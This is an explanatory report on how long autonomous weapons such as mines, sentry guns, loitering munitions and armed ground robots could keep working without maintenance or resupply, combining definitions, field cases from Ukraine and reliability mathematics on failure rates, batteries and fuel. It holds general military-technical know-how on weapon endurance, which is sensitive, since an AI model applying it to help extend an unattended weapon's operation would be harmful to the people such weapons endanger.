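# How long autonomous weapons could keep working without human maintenance

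## What it means for a weapon to outlast its maintainers

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This is close to the definition in the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons, as revised in 2023. *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (DefenseScoop, 2023) gives the revised wording as any weapon system that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". This includes weapons that a person supervises and can override, as long as they can fire without that person. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the revision dropped the word "human" before "operator", but the revision defines an operator as a person, so a gun that takes its orders from another computer is still autonomous.

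Other bodies use nearly the same definition. The Red Cross version, which Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) summarises, adds how the weapon works. Its sensors pick up heat, movement, shape or speed, and it compares the reading with a stored target profile. Governments have also been drafting a definition under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular arms. Their December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) announced in September that the treaty's 128 member states had agreed on the basic elements of a definition. In November the members gave themselves two years to develop an instrument, though News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons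 regulation* (2026) reported that they could not agree to negotiate a binding treaty.

The American and Red Cross definitions set a starting point, the moment of activation, but no end point. The Pentagon directive separately requires that a weapon finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or seek an operator's input. But that rule is for the people who design and approve weapons. Whether a given machine contains such a limit, and whether the limit still works after years of neglect, are engineering questions.

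The definition stretches over machines that have very little in common:

- Mines. The Soviet PMN, a plastic-cased anti-personnel mine, goes off when someone steps on its rubber top. Its whole target profile is the weight of a foot. The Pentagon leaves mines out of its directive and other treaties deal with them, but a mine does what the definition describes, in the crudest way possible.
- Sentry guns, which guard a fixed stretch of ground. South Korea's SGR-A1, which Samsung built for the border with the North, is a machine gun on a mount with cameras that pick out intruders.
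- Close-in air defence guns, which shoot at missiles and aircraft in the last seconds before they hit. The US Navy's Phalanx combines a 20 mm rotary cannon with its own radar and can search, track and fire with nobody at the controls.
- Loitering munitions, drones that circle until they find a target and then dive into it. Israel's Harpy has hunted radar transmitters since the early 1990s, and it arguably meets the Pentagon definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an article from July 2026.
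- Armed ground robots. Project Origin, a US Army test vehicle, took part in a live-fire exercise in 2021, as Breaking Defense noted.
- Uncrewed vessels. Sea Hunter is an experimental American ship, designed to trail submarines with no crew aboard. It would become an autonomous weapon only if the navy armed it and let software choose the targets.

### Maintenance and resupply

All of these except the mine depend on people doing two sorts of work. Maintenance is inspection, servicing, repair and the replacement of parts: someone washes salt off the radar, changes a worn barrel, finds the cracked cable. Resupply is the delivery of fuel, charge, ammunition and spare parts. (A spare part needs both. One person has to bring it and another, often, has to know how to fit it.)

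Resupply and maintenance differ in how well we can predict when a weapon will stop without them. When resupply stops, dividing the fuel in the tank by the amount the weapon burns each hour gives a fair estimate. When maintenance stops, a seal may leak next week or in five years, so the most anyone can give is the probability that the weapon will still work after a given time.

### Three senses of lasting

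"How long would it last?" can mean three things. Operating life is how long a weapon can move or keep watch, and still attack, as its designers intended. Standby life is how long an inactive weapon can still work when triggered. Residual hazard is the danger from a weapon that no longer works as designed but can still explode or injure someone.

The PMN landmine burns no fuel and has no battery, so its operating life, which begins when a soldier buries and arms it, can last many years, until damp, corrosion or perished rubber stops the mechanism. Its standby life, unarmed in a dry crate, would probably be longer still. After the trigger has seized, a footstep may do nothing, but a plough or a fire can still set off the explosive. The differences between operating life, standby life and the life of the explosive are larger for mines with electronic fuzes. A dead battery may end operating life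 within weeks or months of laying, while an unused mine of the same type could sit in a depot for years, and the explosive outlasts both periods.

The lifespan of a small quadcopter carrying a grenade depends on what is measured. Alexey Turchin, in *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* (2018), a paper on drone swarms as a global catastrophic risk, put the battery life of small drones at around ten minutes, enough to fly a kilometre or two. Better ones now fly for several times as long, though still for less than an afternoon. Switched off with a charged battery, the same drone might fly again months later. If it crashes without detonating, its grenade becomes unexploded ordnance, dangerous for as long as the fuze and filling last, which can be decades. The claims that killer drones go dead within the hour and that they would maim people for a generation may therefore both be right.

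A weapon uses up operating life rather than standby life whenever its sensors are monitoring its surroundings. A drone that has landed on a roof with its camera running is still using operating life, though more slowly than in flight. If it has shut down everything except a timer, it is on standby.

### Three ways to lose the maintainers

A weapon's prospects also depend on how much of the surrounding world has stopped along with its maintainers. Three cases span the range.

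In the mildest case, the enemy cuts off a unit but its country still functions. The unit has whatever spares, fuel and ammunition it held when it was cut off, and its mechanics, if they are alive, can keep some machines going with parts from others of the same type. Satellite positioning still works, and headquarters can send orders and software if radio signals get through. The weapons need to last until relief arrives or the stocks run out. If the crew has died or fled, the weapons have only the fuel and ammunition already loaded.

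The next case is the loss of a country's whole supply chain while the rest of the world carries on. The country's depots close, its contractors go home and its factories stop making parts. Other countries still have power, and their navigation satellites still broadcast to anyone with a receiver, so a weapon could keep finding its position after the government that fielded it had ceased to exist. It would lose anything that only that government supplied, such as encryption keys and approved software updates.

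In the extreme case, nobody anywhere maintains the weapons or the satellites, power stations and factories. A machine then has only the energy it carries and whatever it can collect, for instance from sunlight. This could happen even with human survivors, if they lacked parts, tools or training. The extreme case also changes what there is to attack. A Harpy dives on radars, so even one in perfect order has no target if nobody is running a radar.

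### When nobody is left to approve the shot

Many armed drones and robots are not autonomous in the sense defined above, and would soon stop working as weapons without their operators. The Pentagon calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it can engage only the targets, or the specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. In the simplest arrangement, the machine finds a possible target, sends a picture to a person, and fires if the person agrees. Without that person, the machine may still fly, steer and film, but it cannot fire.

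A weapon can still carry out an attack after the person who approved it has died, though not long after. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could pursue a selected target after losing their data link, and Just Security describes a similar ability in the quadcopters that Ukraine sent against Russian airfields in June 2025. It is less clear what an approval covers when the target is a group. In Just Security's example, a brigade launches a swarm at a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. The American definitions do not settle whether the swarm may then hunt for the tanks one by one. With no operator to ask, how long the attack went on would depend on how the software applied the order. The Department of Defense's 2012 directive required that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms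 not select new targets when communications fail, but it does not bind other countries.

A supervised weapon fires unless an operator stops it, so unlike a weapon that needs approval to attack, it would keep attacking with nobody there to intervene. A Phalanx in automatic mode would go on engaging whatever its radar classed as a threat for as long as it had power and ammunition.

Whether a weapon needs a human operator often depends on a setting. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as able to carry out a whole mission while an operator only supervises. But according to a 2023 interview with its chief executive, which Just Security cites, the operator makes the final decision on each target. The same drone could work either way, so if the people running it disappeared, its behavior would depend on the mode they had left it in.

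Weapons that fire without human approval are already in service, and have been for decades if one counts mines, Phalanx and Harpy. The autonomy of newer weapons is harder to establish. Russia began using a loitering munition called the V2U in February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence called it autonomous, and it can reportedly find and attack targets without a radio link. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Human operators had directed it towards the station, and its software then apparently picked the object to hit, probably propane tanks, according to a New York Times investigation relayed by Outlook India. Investigators based this on an Nvidia computer and visual-recognition software found in the wreckage. This is decent evidence of what the drone could do, but much of it comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, who are not neutral.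 A 2021 UN report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones attacking retreating forces in Libya without a data link, but the manufacturer disputes that they chose their own targets.

Just Security found no report that the United States fields offensive weapons of this kind, and no official statement that it does not. US policy does not forbid them. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) called the supposed American requirement for a human in the loop a myth. However, a Defense Department official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive's definition supports Horowitz, since it describes weapons that need no human operator after activation.

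None of this makes the new drones long-lived. The Zaporizhzhia drone seems to have worked alone for the last part of a single flight, and a V2U destroys itself when it hits something. Engineers can make a drone act without human approval by adding a small computer and a camera, but making it run without maintenance takes better bearings, seals and batteries, and a source of energy. An army that expects to lose the drone on its first sortie has no reason to pay for them.

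### Who has asked, and what nobody has tested

Turchin wrote that drones would pose a serious threat only if they could withstand bad weather and operate independently for periods "from days to years", long enough to cross great distances or wait for an opportunity. He compared them to smartphones, which can run for years if someone keeps charging them but lack the moving parts that make drones fragile. He also suggested that self-charging drones lost on a battlefield could roam for a long time, unlike landmines, which go on killing for decades but cannot seek out victims. As a very cheap safeguard, he mentioned an instruction to switch off after ten hours.

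The paper describes what a dangerous swarm would need. It does not estimate what any drone can do, and it gives no failure rates or field data on endurance. Duration is only one of the conditions on Turchin's list, which also includes drones that cost under ten dollars each and weak defences against them. He put the chance of extinction by drone swarm at about one percent, and thought such weapons were much more likely to worsen a catastrophe with other causes, such as a world war.

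Mine-clearance specialists dig up weapons that nobody has serviced since they were laid, and some specialists take the fuzes apart to learn which components have failed. This work provides the best physical evidence of how long weapons last without maintenance, but it concerns the simplest kind of autonomous weapon, one with no engine and usually no software.

Nobody has published a trial in which an armed force activated an autonomous weapon, withdrew everyone who repaired and resupplied it, and recorded when it stopped. This is probably because a trial might take years and would leave a live weapon unattended, and because armies buy weapons on the assumption that mechanics will be there. No country has gone through the extreme case of collapse either. Estimates therefore have to draw on the record of machines that lost their maintainers for other reasons or were built to do without them,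 and on the mathematics of how unrepaired machines fail.

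## How to calculate the life of a machine that is never repaired

Engineers start from the failure rate to estimate what share of a large batch of identical sentry guns will still work after a given time. The failure rate is the chance per unit of time that a working gun will break. At a rate of 0.001 per hour, a gun has about a one in a thousand chance of breaking during each hour it runs.

Manufacturers more often quote the mean time between failures (MTBF), which is a fleet's total operating hours divided by its number of failures. If 100 robots run for 100 hours each and break down ten times in total, their MTBF is 1,000 hours.

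None of those robots ran for 1,000 hours, and perhaps none of them could. Similarly, if one 25-year-old in a thousand dies each year, 25-year-olds as a group have an MTBF of 1,000 years, because the calculation ignores aging. *Limitations of the Exponential Distribution for Reliability Analysis*, from the reliability software company ReliaSoft, points out that MTBF equals the average time to failure only if the failure rate stays constant.

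### Survival at a constant rate

Suppose the rate does stay constant. A machine with an MTBF of 1,000 hours then has a 99.9% chance of getting through any given hour. Its chance of getting through two hours is 0.999 × 0.999, and its chance of getting through 1,000 hours is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 37%. The general formula for the share of machines still working after t hours of running is

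R(t) = exp(−t/MTBF)

where exp(x) means the number 2.718 raised to the power x. So 63% of machines have failed by the time they reach the average life. The median is lower, at 0.693 times the MTBF, which means that half of these machines stop within 693 hours, or 29 days of continuous running. A few long-lived machines pull the average up.

A year has 8,760 hours. The share of machines with a 1,000-hour MTBF that would run through all of them is exp(−8.76), about 0.02%, or one machine in roughly 6,000. For a 90% chance of running for a full year, a machine needs an MTBF of about 83,000 hours, which is nine and a half years. (The 1,000 hours is a round number for the sake of the arithmetic, and a generous one for many field robots.)

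A quadcopter with the same 1,000-hour MTBF and half an hour of battery has a 99.95% chance of reaching the end of its charge, so maintenance hardly matters on such a short flight.

If the failure rate is constant, a machine that has run for five years is exactly as likely to survive the next day as a new one. NIST's *Exponential*, a page in the American standards agency's online statistics handbook, recommends the formula for the middle of a machine's life, after manufacturing defects have shown themselves and before parts start to wear out. Over a machine's whole life, the failure rate falls, stays flat and then rises, a pattern engineers call the bathtub curve. NIST justifies frequent use of the formula on the grounds that most systems spend most of their lives on the flat part. That assumption is reasonable when mechanics retire or overhaul machines before the rise, but a machine that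 nobody retires or overhauls will go on into the rising part unless something else stops it first.

The formula was also popular partly because it was convenient. The National Academies' *Appendix D* gives a short history of the US military's handbook for predicting failures in electronics. The 1965 edition used a single constant rate, 0.4 failures per million hours, for every integrated circuit of the main type. In 1973 the Air Force simplified more detailed models to fit the constant-rate formula. Someone later extended the 1979 edition's model for a small memory chip to one with sixteen times the capacity, and got a predicted MTBF of 13 seconds.

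### Why complicated machines fail sooner

In a series system, every part has to work or the machine stops. If the parts fail independently and at constant rates, the machine's failure rate is the sum of theirs.

In a machine with 200 parts, each with an MTBF of a million hours, any one part has a better than 99% chance of running for a year. But together the parts average 200 failures per million hours, so the machine has an MTBF of only 5,000 hours, about seven months. Its chance of running for a year is 17%.

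In its handbook for reliability engineers, the Rome Laboratory, a US Air Force research centre, did this calculation for an aircraft receiver. The receiver has 341 parts. The connectors are the least reliable, and each fails once per million hours. Together, the parts fail 10.9 times per million hours, which gives a mean time between failures of 92,000 hours, or about ten and a half years. Ten relays and three connectors account for nearly two thirds of the failures.

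The ten-year figure is for a single receiver. Twenty such boxes in series would have an MTBF of 4,600 hours, and a robot also has motors, gears, seals and cables. A very durable computer is therefore a poor guide to how long an armed vehicle would last.

### Machines that wear out

Bearings, tyres and rotor blades become more likely to fail as they age. The usual way to describe this is the Weibull distribution, named after the Swedish engineer Waloddi Weibull, in which the share still working after t hours is

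R(t) = exp(−(t/η)^β)

η (eta) is a measure of typical life, the age by which 63% of the machines have failed. β (beta) sets how the failure rate changes with age. If β is below 1, the rate falls, as it does when faulty units fail early. If β is 1, the rate is constant and the formula reduces to the previous one, with η as the MTBF. If β is above 1, the rate rises. At β = 3, for example, a part that has run twice as long as another is four times as likely to fail in the next hour.

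Abernethy, Breneman and colleagues at Pratt & Whitney set out the method in *Weibull Analysis Handbook*, which they wrote for the US Air Force in 1983. Pratt & Whitney makes jet engines, which have many parts that wear.

Two machines each have an η of 1,000 hours. One fails at a constant rate and the other wears out, with β = 3.

| Hours already run | Still working, β = 1 | Still working, β = 3 | Chance of 100 more hours, β = 1 | Chance of 100 more hours, β = 3 |
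|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 90.5% | 99.9% |
| 500 | 61% | 88% | 90.5% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 37% | 90.5% | 72% |
| 1,500 | 22% | 3% | 90.5% | 49% |

Machines that wear out are more likely to still be running during the first 1,000 hours, so they would look very reliable in a test of only a few weeks. By 2,000 hours, though, only about 0.03% of them are still running, compared with 13.5% of the machines with a constant failure rate.

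β is harder to estimate for real equipment than to use in a calculation. In *Improved Modeling of Maintenance for Future Vertical Lift*, Killian, Cerruto and colleagues tried to estimate it for the Apache attack helicopter from records of when mechanics installed and removed eighteen kinds of component. Most of the components had a β above 1, as one would expect. But when the team fitted one curve to 100,000 simulated lives, they got a β of 0.43, which would mean that an Apache becomes less likely to fail as it ages.

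The team blamed the records. Mechanics often replace a part before it fails, so the Army knows when the part came off but not how long it would have lasted. Pooling short-lived and long-lived parts probably made the problem worse, because the short-lived ones fail first and the rest look increasingly durable, whereas a helicopter stops at the first critical failure. The team recommended testing removed parts until they break, and using a β of 2 until those tests are done.

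The same gap in the records would affect an estimate for an abandoned weapon. The estimate would depend on how long a gearbox lasts past its scheduled replacement, and no one can learn that from gearboxes that are replaced on schedule.

### The maintenance-free operating period

The last two columns of the table show what aviation engineers call maintenance-free operating period success. A maintenance-free operating period is a stated period that a machine must complete, with a stated probability, without any maintenance. For a machine of age t, the chance of completing a further period T is the share that reach age t + T divided by the share that reach age t:

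exp[(t/η)^β − ((t+T)/η)^β]

For the worn machine at 1,000 hours, the sum is exp(1³ − 1.1³) = exp(−0.331), which gives the 72%.

*Product Support in a Maintenance Free Operating Period Strategy* (Bellocchio, Pegues and Chetcuti, 2021) traces the maintenance-free operating period to the Royal Air Force's Ultra Reliable Aircraft study in the late 1990s, and credits an engineer named Kumar with the probability measure in 1999. It also repeats a complaint that mean time between failures (MTBF) goes with a "culture of the inevitability and acceptability of failures". An air force that plans around an average accepts that some aircraft will break down at awkward times. To guarantee a period without maintenance, it has to work out when each part is likely to fail.

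The definition allows routine replenishment, so a crew can refuel the aircraft during the period as long as nobody has to fix it. The period is therefore a good measure of what a machine can do without maintenance when resupply continues. The definition also assumes a recovery period afterwards, in which mechanics replace any parts that would put the next period at risk. Without this work, the aircraft starts its second period with all the wear from the first.

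A machine that fails at a constant rate needs a mean time between failures of about 950 hours to have a 90% chance of running for 100 hours without a failure. Bellocchio and his co-authors reported that an earlier team had simulated a future US Army helicopter and judged the reliability needed for a 100-hour maintenance-free period impractical and "cost prohibitive". In the cadets' paper, the current Apache's maintenance-free period is under ten flight hours.

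### Hours in use and hours at rest

So far the clock has run only while the machine does. A weapon that spends most of its time switched off lasts longer by the calendar, but rest does not stop ageing altogether. If d is the share of time in use, then

effective failure rate = d × operating rate + (1 − d) × resting rate

PTC, another maker of reliability software, uses this formula in its products. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *ETL 1110-2-560* (2001) uses a similar duty factor for the machinery of canal locks. In its example, a lock opens and closes 11,799 times in a year and takes four minutes each time, so the machinery runs for 787 hours and d is about 0.09.

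A ground robot with a 1,000-hour MTBF that runs for one hour a day has a d of 1/24. If its failure rate at rest is 1/100 of its rate while running, its effective rate is about 51 failures per million hours, and its mean life is about 19,500 hours, or 2.2 years. If it never failed at rest, its mean life would be 2.7 years.

The hundredfold reduction is an assumption and may be too large. The Rome Laboratory mentioned an old rule of thumb that dormant equipment fails a tenth as often, then calculated the dormant failure rate part by part. The MTBF of its aircraft receiver rose from 92,000 hours to 880,000 when the receiver was switched off but still hanging under an aircraft in flight, which is close to the old rule. Connectors failed 200 times less often when dormant, but relays and switches only five times less often. With a tenfold reduction, the mean life of the robot that runs for an hour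 a day falls to about ten months, and seven in ten such robots fail while switched off. A robot in a dry shed might do better than the receiver did in flight, though NASA's *Designing for Dormant Reliability* warns that rates from older parts may not apply to newer ones.

NASA's guideline also sorts resting parts by how they fail. Electronics have no fixed resting life and fail more or less at random, mostly from hidden manufacturing defects. Many mechanical parts, and organic materials such as rubber, degrade slowly and fairly predictably. Batteries and gas generators have short shelf lives. A constant failure rate at rest suits only the electronics. The other parts have a fairly low failure rate for a while, and then it climbs, so the 2.2 years could be much too long for a robot with a perishable battery.

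The formula also leaves out the strain of switching on. *Dormancy and Power On-Off Cycling Effects on Electronic Equipment and Part Reliability* (Dauer, Cottrell and Gagnier) gives separate failure rates for dormancy and for on-off cycles in military electronics. Suppose that the robot has a one in 10,000 chance of failing each time it starts. Starting once a day would reduce its mean life only from 2.2 years to about 2.1. But a sentry that wakes every ten minutes to look around for 25 seconds also runs for one hour a day, and it starts 144 times. Its mean life would be about two months.

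### The last machine in a fleet

A thousand machines do not last a thousand times as long as one, but the last of them does outlive the average. The calculation is simple at a constant failure rate. With 1,000 machines and an MTBF of 1,000 hours, the first failure comes after about one hour. When 500 are left, failures come every two hours. The last two machines take 500 hours on average to become one, and the last one runs for another 1,000. Adding up all these waits gives the expected life of the last of N machines:

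MTBF × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N), or roughly MTBF × (ln N + 0.58)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which grows very slowly. For 1,000 machines the multiplier is about 7.5, so the last one stops after about 7,500 hours, or ten months. For a million machines the multiplier is about 14, so the last one stops after roughly twenty months, which is about twice as long for a thousand times as many machines.

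Most of the fleet fails long before then. Half of the thousand machines stop in the first 29 days and nine tenths in the first 96. During the last four months, ten or fewer are working. Whether these count as a surviving weapon depends on what they do. A single air defence gun could still shoot at an aircraft, but a drone swarm that relies on numbers would have stopped being a threat months earlier.

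Wear-out greatly shortens the tail of machines that last much longer than average, because all the machines age together. With β = 3, the last of 1,000 machines lasts about 2.2 times as long as the average one, and the last of a million about 2.7 times.

### Redundancy

Redundancy means giving a machine more than one of the same component, so that it keeps working when one fails. If two computers run side by side and either can do the job, the machine loses its computing only when both have failed. The fleet formula with N = 2 gives the average time until that happens. Two computers with an MTBF of 1,000 hours each last 1,500 hours on average, and a third adds only about 333 hours.

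A second computer helps most on short missions. Over 100 hours, one such computer has a 9.5% chance of failing, and the chance that both computers in a pair fail is 0.9%. Over 3,000 hours, those chances rise to 95% and more than 90%.

Aircraft get much more out of redundancy than this because mechanics replace a failed unit before the other fails. Suppose a crew checks both computers after every ten-hour flight. The chance that both fail on the same flight is about one in 10,000, so the pair would run for about 100,000 hours on average before both failed. Without repairs, the average is 1,500 hours. A reliability figure for a redundant system is therefore of little use here unless we know whether it assumes repairs.

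Keeping the second computer switched off until it is needed makes the pair last longer, because a computer ages more slowly when it is off. If its failure rate while off is a tenth of its rate while running, the pair lasts about 1,900 hours. But the machine has to detect the first failure and start the spare, and NASA's guideline points out that a spare that has failed in storage provides no redundancy.

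According to Bellocchio and colleagues, the engineer Relf introduced the first design method for maintenance-free periods. Relf listed six ways to lengthen them, including redundancy and letting a system rearrange itself around a fault, both of which should work without people. But the list also included scheduled replacement of ageing parts and systems that predict failures, which are mostly useful when someone is there to do the maintenance. Redundancy also adds weight, so a small drone can carry a second navigation chip but cannot easily carry a second set of motors.

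### Where the sums go wrong

Most of the formulas above assume that machines fail independently, but cold weather can stop many at once. If people abandon 1,000 robots on 1 April, all with an MTBF of 1,000 hours and all running continuously on an outside power supply, about six should still be running on 1 November. If a hard frost that night cracks the same seal in every one, the last survivors stop after seven months, not the ten that the formula predicts. With a million robots, about 5,900 would reach the frost, and it would stop all of them too.

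A common-cause failure disables many machines for the same reason. A software fault can do this quickly, since machines with identical code may all crash on the same date or the same input. Two computers in one robot can also fail together if they run the same program. For a large fleet, shared causes probably matter more than the mean time between failures (MTBF), because extra machines only protect against independent failures.

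Many failures only degrade a machine, but the calculation also assumes that it either works or does not. A robot with a clouded camera may still drive and shoot, but less accurately, and one with a dead radio may work as before. A fleet's MTBF may count all of these failures. If only one in five stops the robot, a 1,000-hour MTBF means it runs for an average of 5,000 hours before stopping. That estimate is too high if one fault leads to another, as when a leaking seal lets grit into a bearing.

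The mean time between failures (MTBF) of a maintained fleet may underestimate how long an abandoned weapon would last, because crews report faults that the weapon could keep working with. But it may also be an overestimate, because crews clean, grease and replace parts, which prevents failures that an abandoned weapon would have. The calculation also doesn't account for anyone using parts from failed machines to keep others working.

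Engineers can avoid relying on such records by modelling the physical process of wear, for example by calculating how fast a crack grows under a known load. *NASA Methodology for Physics of Failure-Based Reliability Assessments Handbook* (Lindsey, 2024) describes methods of this sort. They suit a weapon whose wear can be modelled, but somebody still has to guess how much the weapon will be used, and in what weather, after people have left.

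## Fuel, batteries, sunlight and ammunition

A weapon that moves or keeps watch uses energy constantly and usually runs out long before a part is likely to break. The table shows the endurance of six uncrewed machines, or how long each can run on one full tank or charge. The last column gives the chance that each would break down before then, assuming the 1,000-hour MTBF from the earlier examples.

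| Machine | Endurance | Chance of breaking down first |
|---|---|---|
| Small quadcopter | about 30 minutes | 0.05% |
| Switchblade 600, a short-range loitering munition | about 40 minutes | 0.07% |
| Termit, a Ukrainian battery ground robot | about 5 hours | 0.5% |
| Harop, a long-range Israeli loitering munition | about 9 hours | 0.9% |
| MQ-9 Reaper, a large American drone with a turboprop engine | about 27 hours | 2.7% |
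| Sea Hunter, a diesel uncrewed vessel | about 35 days | 57% |

Most of these are manufacturers' figures, for good weather and a light load. A quadcopter carrying a grenade can't fly for as long, and neither can a Reaper with a full set of missiles. The Termit figure comes from use at the front. A Ukrainian soldier cited by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, said that his unit sent one Termit on 18 sorties in a month, during which it moved for 88.5 hours. That is an average of nearly five hours a sortie, though the crew may have changed batteries on the way. Sea Hunter's figure is its published range, 10,000 nautical miles, divided by its speed of 12 knots.

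Sea Hunter is the exception, because its fuel lasts so long that a vessel with a mean time between failures (MTBF) of 1,000 hours would probably break down before using it up.

An autonomous weapon can run much longer on the same fuel or battery charge if it stays still. A robot that empties a 5 kWh battery in five hours of driving draws 1 kW. If it parks and powers only its cameras and computers, which draw 50 W, the same charge lasts about four days.

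Burning fuel instead of using a battery also extends a drone's range. Petrol holds around 50 times as much energy per kilogram as a lithium battery, but a very small engine wastes most of it as heat, which leaves an advantage of perhaps five to ten times for the same weight. Turchin overestimated this advantage, expecting a small combustion engine to carry a drone hundreds of times farther than a battery could. But his estimate that a fuel-burning drone could fly 1,000 km was sound. Russia's Shahed attack drones fly farther than that, though they weigh about 200 kg.

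### Forty-five days at a crossroads

In the summer of 2025, a Ukrainian tracked robot armed with a heavy machine gun, the Droid TW 12.7, held a front-line position for 45 days. Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026) reports that its operator was about 10 km away. The robot was therefore not autonomous, but it needed recharging and ammunition as an autonomous one would.

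During the Ukrainian robot's 45 days at the front, a crew serviced it every two days, according to Charter 97 (2026), a Belarusian news site. Each service took about four hours at first, and two hours after the unit bought extra batteries, which suggests that charging had taken up half the time. *A Ukrainian unit told us how its lone gun-toting robot fought off Russians*, an interview with the unit's commander, adds that the crew serviced the gun and restocked its ammunition. The robot returned to cover every evening, according to Defence Leaders' *Ukrainian Combat Robot Holds Frontline Position for Six Weeks*.

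The 45-day record therefore amounts to about 22 stretches of two days each. Nearly all the accounts trace back to one officer, call sign Makar, and Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat robot equipped with Browning 12.7 mm heavy machine gun* notes that he gave one of the interviews to the robot's manufacturer. A manufacturer has good reason to stress the 45 days but no obvious reason to invent the servicing, so the two-day interval is probably the more reliable figure.

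### How rechargeable batteries age

A lithium-ion cell stores energy by moving lithium ions from one electrode to the other. During the first charge, a thin film forms on the graphite electrode. The film protects the electrode, but it keeps thickening and absorbing lithium that can then no longer carry charge, so the cell stores less energy over time. The cell's internal resistance also rises, which makes it harder to deliver the bursts of current needed for take-off.

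Part of this loss comes from use, which engineers measure in cycles. One cycle is a full battery's worth of discharge, so two half-discharges make one cycle. By convention, a battery is worn out when it can hold only 80% of its original charge. The light, powerful packs in small drones typically reach that point after 300 to 500 cycles. Lithium iron phosphate cells, common in ground vehicles, can last 2,000 or more but are heavier.

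The rest of the loss comes with age, even if the battery is never used. Heat and a high state of charge speed it up. A cell stored full at room temperature may lose a tenth of its capacity or more in a year, while one stored half-charged in a cool shed loses a few percent. Batteries in abandoned weapons would often lose capacity at the faster rate, because an army that expects an attack keeps them full.

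An empty battery is in more danger than a full one. Cells slowly discharge themselves, and the electronics attached to them draw a little more. If the voltage falls too far, copper inside the cell dissolves, and it can cause a short circuit when someone recharges it. Many battery packs contain a circuit that refuses to charge a cell in this state. A robot that drives until its battery is flat may therefore be beyond recharging a few months later, whereas a drone with a dry fuel tank could fly again after years if its engine and seals were sound. (Missiles and mine fuzes mostly use non-rechargeable batteries, which age differently.)

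At −20 °C a typical lithium-ion cell delivers perhaps half to two thirds of its normal charge, and it recovers when it warms up. But charging a cell below freezing coats its graphite electrode with metallic lithium, which permanently damages the cell.

### How long fuel keeps

Aging fuel limits weapons that park with full tanks and any machine that could refuel from a depot, but it doesn't affect a drone that will burn its whole tank the same day.

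Petrol, which powers most small piston-engined drones, spoils fastest. Its lightest components evaporate, so the engine becomes hard to start, and the rest reacts with oxygen to form gum that blocks jets and injectors. Petrol lasts about three to six months in a vented tank. In a sealed container with a chemical stabiliser, it can last about two years. Petrol that contains ethanol also absorbs water from the air, and enough water makes the ethanol separate out and sink.

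Diesel keeps for roughly six months to a year without special care, and for several years if someone drains off the water, filters the fuel and adds a biocide. Microbes live where water meets fuel at the bottom of a tank, and the sludge they produce clogs filters. Summer-grade diesel also starts to form wax crystals around freezing point, and a few degrees lower the wax can block a filter in every vehicle in a depot on the same night.

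Jet fuel is a kind of kerosene and evaporates much less than petrol. It can stay usable for several years if kept sealed and dry, and air forces test old stocks rather than throw them away at a fixed date. As with diesel, someone has to remove the water.

Fuel past these dates may still burn, and an old diesel engine can run on more degraded fuel than a modern one with fine injectors. The periods are best read as the time after which starting becomes unreliable.

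### Aircraft that fly on sunlight

The Zephyr, a solar-electric aircraft that the Airbus subsidiary AALTO builds to carry telephone and camera equipment, has made the longest flights without any delivery of fuel. It has a 25-metre wingspan, weighs 70 kg and flies in the stratosphere, above the clouds, where solar power charges the batteries that keep it aloft at night. According to AALTO's *Solar-Powered Flight and Payload*, its endurance record rose from 26 days in 2018 to more than 67 in 2025.

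The 2022 aircraft took off from Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona on 15 June and flew for 64 days. The U.S. Army's *APNT/Space CFT concludes high altitude experimentation* (2022) called the end of the flight an "unexpected termination". According to Aerospace America, the aircraft hit severe turbulence in a storm while coming down from the stratosphere. AALTO then rewrote the control software so that the aircraft could respond to turbulence by itself, partly by running its two propellers at different speeds.

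The next Zephyr took off from Kenya on 20 February 2025 and stayed up for 67 days, 6 hours and 52 minutes, AALTO announced. That broke the record for any kind of aircraft, which two men had set in 1958 and 1959 by circling over Nevada in a Cessna and hoisting up fuel from a truck driving below them. The Zephyr had to ditch in the Indian Ocean on 28 April, short of the company's target of 200 days. Weeks later the company was still investigating why it ditched. As of October 2026 the flight still held the record for fixed-wing aircraft, according to Sur in English's *Aertec to design ‘brain’ of solar-powered Zephyr aircraft*.

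The one known cause is weather, which an aircraft this light can barely survive below the stratosphere. Pilots on the ground were also steering it around hazards. Without them, a Zephyr would probably last weeks before a storm at low altitude destroyed it. With a crew watching, a Zephyr can land safely, as one of AALTO's did after 13 days.

An airship needs less energy to stay up because helium supports it. A Sceye airship left New Mexico on 9 August 2026, flew to Japan and back, and landed on 5 September, according to New Atlas' *Flying cell tower beams phone signal to Japan from 10 miles up*. But helium leaks, so it also has to be replaced.

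None of these aircraft carries weapons, and the Zephyr could hardly carry any. A single Hellfire, the missile Reapers fire, weighs about 50 kg. A solar aircraft could find targets for other machines, but a useful armed version would have to be much bigger.

### Docks, and a robot that was to burn wood

A drone charging dock is a weatherproof box with a lid that opens, a landing pad and electrical contacts. The drone flies out, comes back and recharges with nobody present. Companies already sell docks for drones that inspect pipelines and guard sites.

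Solar panels could keep a drone dock powered even after the grid fails. Two square metres of panel at 20% efficiency, with the equivalent of four hours of full sun a day, collect 1.6 kWh. Allowing for losses, that is enough to recharge a 75 Wh drone battery about 18 times a day. The weak points are mechanical, since the lid has to open, the contacts have to stay clean and the drone has to land on the pad. Manufacturers have advertised docks that need maintenance about every six months. Because the drone has to return on the same charge, it can guard only the few kilometres around the dock.

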